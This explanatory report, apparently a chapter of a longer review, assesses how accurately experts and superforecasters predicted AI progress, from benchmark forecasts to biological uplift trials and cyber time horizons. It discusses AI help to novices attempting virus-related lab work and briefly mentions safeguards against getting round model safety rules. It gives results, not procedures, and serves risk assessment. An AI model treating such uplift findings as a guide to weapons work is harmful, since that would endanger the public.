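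Findings from older models are not necessarily out of date, as Gringras and Salahshoor themselves stress, and they did not rerun any of the studies on newer models. How much age matters depends on what the study found. The best models of 2026 can very likely do any task that a 2024 model could, but a 2024 model's failure is weak evidence about what today's models can do. Findings that AI can't do something therefore go out of date much faster than findings that it can, and for dangerous capabilities they are also more harmful to get wrong.

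Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. The models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with an interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Older models therefore don't seem to explain why some papers were negative and others positive, though many of the negative conclusions could still be out of date.

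More importantly, both collections cover applied fields, so they show what a doctor or a lawyer would learn from the literature but not how current the research on catastrophic risk is. Safety research is probably closer to the frontier, because safety researchers often publish preprints or post results on their own websites. In the *Frontier Lag* data, the median gap was 2.91 points for preprints on arXiv and 12.63 for journal articles. Evaluators such as METR also test some models before release.

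But safety studies that need human participants, such as the wet-laboratory trial of biological uplift covered in a later chapter, can't avoid the delays of a trial. Such studies are also rare in medicine, where 0.7% of the records on safety guardrails used a randomised or other prospective design, compared with 2.5% of all records.

### A checklist for reporting

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, that includes the exact model version, how and when researchers accessed it, the prompts, the tools and the number of runs. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it doesn't state the model version, the level of capability it claims to measure, and whether reasoning was on. For example, a paper on GPT-5.4 mini could claim to measure what people commonly use, but not the frontier. They think reporting these three items would take about two sentences.

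The test date is not one of the three compulsory items, which is strange, since missing dates cause much of the uncertainty in Gringras and Salahshoor's own study. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. A separate specification of the checklist requires both the test date and the model version, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two sets of requirements.

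Better reporting would let readers see that a model is old, but it wouldn't make anyone test a newer one, so the researchers suggest that funders pay for access to the leading models. They plan to repeat the audit in the second quarter of 2028.

### The production cycle of an expert report

Reviews add another delay because reviewers have to wait for studies to appear and then write about them. In the medical records, the models named in reviews were about ten and a half months older than those in ordinary empirical studies.

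The *International AI Safety Report* is produced faster than that. The first edition came out in January 2025, and planning for the second ran from February to July. The writing team has over 30 members. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then a consolidated draft goes to the panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Even with this many reviewers, the finished report came out only two months after its evidence cut-off.

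But policymakers use an edition until the next one arrives. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the evidence in the latest edition was eleven months old. The frontier gains about 13 ECI points in eleven months, which is more than the median gap in *Frontier Lag*.

The shorter updates between editions help because they can correct the fastest-changing findings without repeating the whole review. For example, the coding tasks that Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 took half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, so a policymaker still using the old figure would have been wrong by a factor of three.

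## How accurate have experts' forecasts of AI progress been?

Experts have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Their forecasts from 2022 were far too low. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, people who follow AI closely came near the actual results on most benchmarks, but a more eminent panel that began forecasting later that year also underestimated progress. A few well-known forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, mostly from company leaders and people who expect superintelligence soon.

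### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the tournament, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance of catastrophes by 2100 and answered short-run questions that could be scored within a few years. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first gave their own forecasts, then experts discussed theirs with other experts and superforecasters with other superforecasters, and finally the two groups debated their forecasts in mixed teams. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, which gave participants a reason to say what they believed.

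By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of these were about how AI would do on tests. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

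| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures are presumably the probabilities that forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. If so, forecasters who were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic would average about 50% over many such questions. The experts averaged half that, and the superforecasters a fifth.

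Better language models drove all four results, so the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities gives odds of about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but that is only correct if the results were independent.

Other forecasters made the same mistake at about the same time. In a contest that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, quotes Steinhardt's finding that the actual results fell in the far upper tail of their predictions.

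### Scoring the olympiad forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Since an AI did reach gold standard, o is 1, and the two groups' forecasts score

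experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Both scores are much worse than a 50% forecast would have received. The experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their score is only slightly better, because Brier scores differ little between two forecasts close to zero when the event happens.

A score on one question is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, which can only be judged from an average over many questions. Events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times, so even an ideal forecaster would sometimes score 0.955.

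### Experts against simple rules

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

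But individual participants did not beat two very simple rules. One rule predicts that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat "no change", but not enough to beat the trend. (Forecasting systems built on language models are a newer rival. Professional forecasters still led them in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, but by too little to be significant.)

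The comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on bioweapons and renewable energy, so it does not show that simple rules would have been enough for AI. Predicting "no change" would have failed badly on MATH. Extending a trend also requires choosing which trend to extend. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

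Todd's second mistake, an easy one to make with benchmarks, was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, like a rise from 10% to 12%. He now thinks it is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%. The S-shaped curve behind the ECI implies nearly the same thing, because at low scores a steady gain in capability multiplies the score instead of adding a fixed number of points. Forecasts that extend a straight line from a low score will therefore usually be too low.

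The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by a factor of at least 30. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology and less accurate on AI, apparently because they expected less change in both.

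### Does accuracy show whose risk estimates to trust?

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would help identify the people with the best judgement about existential risk. But the correlations between accuracy and participants' estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant, so the results don't show that better forecasters were more likely to expect a catastrophe or to dismiss one.

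One likely reason is that people can agree about AI progress and still disagree about its effects. In a small pilot soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When participants were asked to assume that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were almost the same, at 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

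The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about harm. The pilot included four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups remained far apart even when they supposed that progress became three or ten times as fast, because superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such effects. The sample was tiny, and METR warns that the experts were not representative of AI experts in general. But if the pattern holds more widely, checking the accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts will not show who is right about catastrophe.

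Questions about 2030 could be more informative. In one, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the risk of this leading to something as bad as human extinction above 10%.

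| Question | Starting level, including o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
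| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with, and 1 matches human experts. The forecast of 1.1 looks almost exact, but the outcome is based on Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher.

Luck also helped make the FrontierMath forecast accurate. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. Combined, the forecasts were almost exactly right. In addition, OpenAI measured the starting score itself, but the final score was measured by Epoch AI, whose tests often give somewhat lower results.

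Among the benchmarks, the clearest error was on Cybench, where forecasts were too low. Some respondents ignored the trend and reasoned that the tasks sounded hard. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, partly because respondents knew that companies work hard to improve their scores on it.

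Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The ranges contained it 76.5% of the time for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and between 85% and 87% for the other three benchmarks. The average was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. This counts against the claim that progress keeps surprising experts. However, only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges. Everyone who answered a question was also judged against the same outcome, so a single year in which results happened to fall close to the forecasts could make them all look well calibrated.

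Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Only 57.7% of their ranges for revenue contained the outcome. The survey gave a starting figure that was months old and too low, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents thought revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

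Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels in its safety framework. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge forecasters by, and the answers depended on OpenAI's decisions. The largest error was on CBRN risks. Many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and biologists made a similar mistake, which the next chapter covers.

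Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has a longer record on yes-or-no questions about AI. In an older analysis, its average Brier score on these questions was 0.207. A forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome a probability of 54.5% would get the same score, which is slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Critics called Metaculus's score close to chance. Metaculus disputed this, pointing out that its forecasts beat simple baselines and did better on numerical questions.

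Forecasting platforms are much better overall than this suggests. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found consistent errors in some important areas.

### Why did the 2025 survey go better?

The most obvious reason is that respondents forecast only one year ahead, while participants in the 2022 tournament had to forecast two or three. Accuracy depends heavily on how far ahead people forecast. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

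The respondents had also seen much more evidence. By early 2025 they knew about ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, and the survey listed the current score for each benchmark. The tournament's participants faced 172 questions, many of them on subjects far from AI.

Finally, AI Digest's readers had chosen to subscribe to a newsletter about AI progress, and most expected that progress to be fast, so they weren't a random sample of experts. Their forecasts might have been less accurate in a year of slow progress. Within the survey, though, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't significant.

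### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more systematic test in June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers new questions every month, and the institute plans to run it for three years. About 340 experts joined at the start, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

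Experts from different professions made similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than chance would produce. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, they usually expected less progress.

AI progress has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

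The experts' error looks more dramatic than it was because the benchmark is small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts were off by about three problems.

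In April and May 2026, starting from a published record of 1.5 hours, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Todd says AI passed the 3-hour mark in April, so some panellists may have predicted for December what an existing model could already do. If so, they were partly wrong about the present, and knowing more about unreleased or newly announced models would have helped them more than better forecasting.

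The panel's forecasts on FrontierMath are the best reason to doubt that a short forecast period explains the AI Digest result. In August 2025, Todd, a panel member, predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of his colleagues expected. AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and they made their forecasts several months before the panel did. The panel did worse despite having more recent information. People who follow AI progress closely may have a better feel for benchmarks than distinguished researchers who work on other things.

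Todd chose which questions to discuss in his comparison, which isn't an official scoring of the panel. In most of the results he gives, the forecasts were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most panellists thought that AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high.

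Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. In 2022, superforecasters expected less from AI than experts did. Now they expect AI to complete 8-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

### A disputed question about scenarios

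One of LEAP's best-known results is harder to interpret than it first appeared. Panellists were given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute announced as the chance the average expert gave it, although panellists hadn't given a probability.

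The share of people expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that it will happen. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist could answer 23% because they are sure that opinions will be split or because they are very unsure which scenario will happen. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its wording in December 2025 to describe the panellists' predictions correctly.

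Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This is reasonable, but it means that people with very different expectations could have chosen the same answer. Questions whose answer is a definite number, such as a benchmark score, are much more useful for judging accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments about milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

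### Forecasts that were too fast

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, and two of its authors have checked them. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the quantities it could measure were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. At 65%, a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

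Progress relative to the predictions varied widely between measures. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by category before averaging, but counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% in February.

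The forecasters graded their own predictions, and one result shows how much the grade can depend on their choice of baseline. METR's 80% time horizon had advanced at 66% of the pace shown in the graph they originally published. That graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical path from their model at the time. Readers who relied on the graph would have expected much faster progress than the model implied.

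Company leaders have also been too optimistic, though sources disagree about how much. Todd thinks they were only slightly early, and that it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only success was the prediction of an olympiad gold medal, which most of the tournament's participants had thought very unlikely to come so soon. The ledger covers a small selection of especially high-profile predictions. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a failure, although the difference between being six months and twenty years too early matters a lot for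 planning.

The more serious objection is that forecasters may be predicting the wrong measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares forecasts of the time horizon with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would suggest.

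Naam uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found a marked acceleration, because the company has not published figures of the same quality. Still, his comparison is a good reason not to treat a correct benchmark forecast as a correct forecast of what AI can do at work. For example, the AI Digest respondents were nearly right about RE-Bench, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, so a score above the human baseline does not mean that AI can run a research project with millions of lines of code.

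## Do specialists judge biological and cyber capabilities correctly?

Biology specialists have both underestimated and overestimated AI by wide margins. In one survey, most thought AI would not match top virologists on a difficult written test until after 2030, but it did so within months. In a later survey, most expected AI to help beginners in a real laboratory far more than it did. In cybersecurity, the errors have mostly been underestimates, with new models exceeding the trends that government testers had measured.

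### When would AI match the best virologists?

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure troubleshooting, or working out why a complex virology experiment failed and how to fix it. Safety experts have long seen troubleshooting as one of the main obstacles for terrorists who want to make a biological weapon. Even virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and, according to METR (2026), beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

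In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and most thought it would happen after 2030. SecureBio and the institute later found that o3 had matched a top-performing team by April 2025.

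Part of this error was about what AI could already do. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, and public models had overtaken individual virologists on the VCT many months before the test's creators could confirm it. The forecasters also had to guess how well the virologists would do, because Williams and colleagues measured the human teams only after collecting the forecasts. The forecasters may therefore have overestimated the virologists as well as underestimated AI.

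### What did the experts think a high score would mean?

The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Assuming AI would match the top team on the VCT by early 2026, the median estimate was 1.5%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The estimate was strangely high for a test score. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, which is much closer to an actual weapon. Their median estimate then was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the written test. The difference may be noise, since these are medians from a small group. Experts who expected success on the VCT after 2030 would also have taken early success as a sign that AI was advancing faster than they thought, which could raise their estimate for other reasons. But the answers suggest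 that many experts assumed a model that could pass the test would also help greatly in practice.

They were more optimistic about safeguards. In the influenza scenario, the estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round the safety rules, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

### A trial with 153 novices

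Uplift is how much access to a model improves someone's success compared with their other resources alone. Active Site, a research non-profit, tested this in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological samples (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

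Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that resembled making a virus from its genetic code, but used a virus that can't replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

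| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.759), and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

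The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for far higher success rates, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

They therefore ran an additional analysis that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The model put the probability that AI helped at all with the core sequence at 78%. This is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes, because Hong and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. But the AI group was also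 ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that they tracked, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none. (The 21 steps are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, since the same people took them.)

### Who predicted the trial best?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for the three core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table shows the forecast with AI divided by the forecast without it.

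| Group | With AI | Internet only | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

Virologists' median forecasts were furthest from both success rates, superforecasters' were closest, and biosecurity experts' were in between. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was significant. The gap closest to significance was between virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate (P = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew the samples at random, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time. This was also only one trial. Superforecasters often expect less change than specialists do, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI benchmarks in 2022 and more accurate here.

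The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners. They thought that 30% would succeed using only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. Dividing one of their group medians by the other gives an implied uplift of 1.3, close to the later estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. This method is crude, and the match may be a coincidence. Still, people who do this work every day may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

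The forecasts as a whole look too high, even if AI's effect is at the top of the estimated range. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.35, the top of that range, gives about 16%, which equals the superforecasters' median but is far below the overall median of 27%.

### Did the result change anyone's mind about risk?

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after seeing the results and each other's predictions. On the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By Parry and colleagues' own count, 40% of these forecasters revised their estimates down, although they write in their summary that most did.

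A small revision was reasonable because the trial was about one obstacle to making a weapon, and most people who could overcome it would never want to make one. Forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk at 0.7%. They treat laboratory uplift as relevant, but they don't expect risk to rise in proportion to it.

The 0.3% starting point is harder to explain, because the earlier panel had said that AI matching top virologists would raise the annual risk to 1.5%. o3 had matched them by the time of the later survey, but the median was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels may have had quite different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a good reason not to treat 1.5% as the experts' estimate of the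 risk today.

### Why do test scores and laboratory results differ?

Both results can be correct because the VCT and the trial measure different things. On the VCT, a specialist has already described the problem in precise terms, and the model only has to answer. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to find it less helpful.

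Some of the gap appears even without physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology problems solvable at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models did alone, apparently because they failed to draw out the models' full abilities or overruled correct answers.

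Poor use of AI can't fully explain the trial's results, though. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and the think tank RAND analyzed the participants' chats and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that, in DNA assembly, participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

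How long the trial's result remains valid depends on why the beginners failed. A better chatbot might not help much if they lacked practical skill, but newer models could help a lot more if the problem was that the chatbot gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

The trial also differs from a real attempt in ways that could make its result too reassuring or too alarming. Participants had a ready-made laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, and in those respects a real attempt would be harder. But they had only eight weeks, worked alone and were mostly inexperienced with AI. METR says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can ask AI better questions and spot more of its errors. They may well be the first group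 that AI helps to a dangerous degree, but no comparable trial has tested them.

### Other evidence on novices

Two months before Hong and colleagues published their results, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a more worrying account. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible plan for recreating a virus were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. It also reported that in AISI's internal studies, novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed.

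This conflicts less with the trial than it seems to. Writing a plan is different from carrying it out, and AISI checked only some of the AI-generated plans in a laboratory. The statement that novices can succeed with AI also doesn't include how many would have succeeded without it, as five people did in Active Site's trial. The finding about heavier use does conflict with the trial, but AISI gave no figures for it.

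The press made the findings sound stronger. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made people "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible plan. But odds are not probabilities. Suppose 20% of people could write a feasible plan without AI. Their odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and 4.7 times that is 1.175, which corresponds to a probability of

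1.175 / (1 + 1.175) ≈ 54%

In this example, AI makes success 2.7 times as likely, not almost five times.

### What is known about 2026 models?

No published trial appears to have tested whether models from 2026 help novices in a wet laboratory. Active Site wants to repeat its study, but METR says the first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each model.

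Recent benchmarks get closer to laboratory work but don't involve novices. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well AI agents choose the next experiment when given the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't applied it. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's decision may not be the only good one.

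In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* acknowledges that tests using images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. This supports the view that older tests were too tidy, but the new benchmark still tests models rather than the people using them. Better evidence may come from Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

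The forecasters expect little change for now. Their median prediction for a repeat with 2026 models was 7% success with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. Half of the predictions for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range for a trial in which one participant's success or failure changes the result by 1.3 percentage points. After overestimating the first result, the forecasters may have kept their new predictions too close to it.

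### The speed of progress in cybersecurity

AISI measures cyber progress with time horizons, as METR does for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon grows each year by a factor of

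2^(12/d)

A doubling time of eight months means growth by a factor of about 2.8 over a year, while 4.7 months means a factor of about 5.9, so someone who planned on the older figure would have expected less than half as much growth. Some of the revision could come from leaving out slower years, because the two estimates may not cover the same period. AISI's December chart went back to early 2023, while the February figure starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. AISI had also called the eight months an upper bound, which readers could easily miss.

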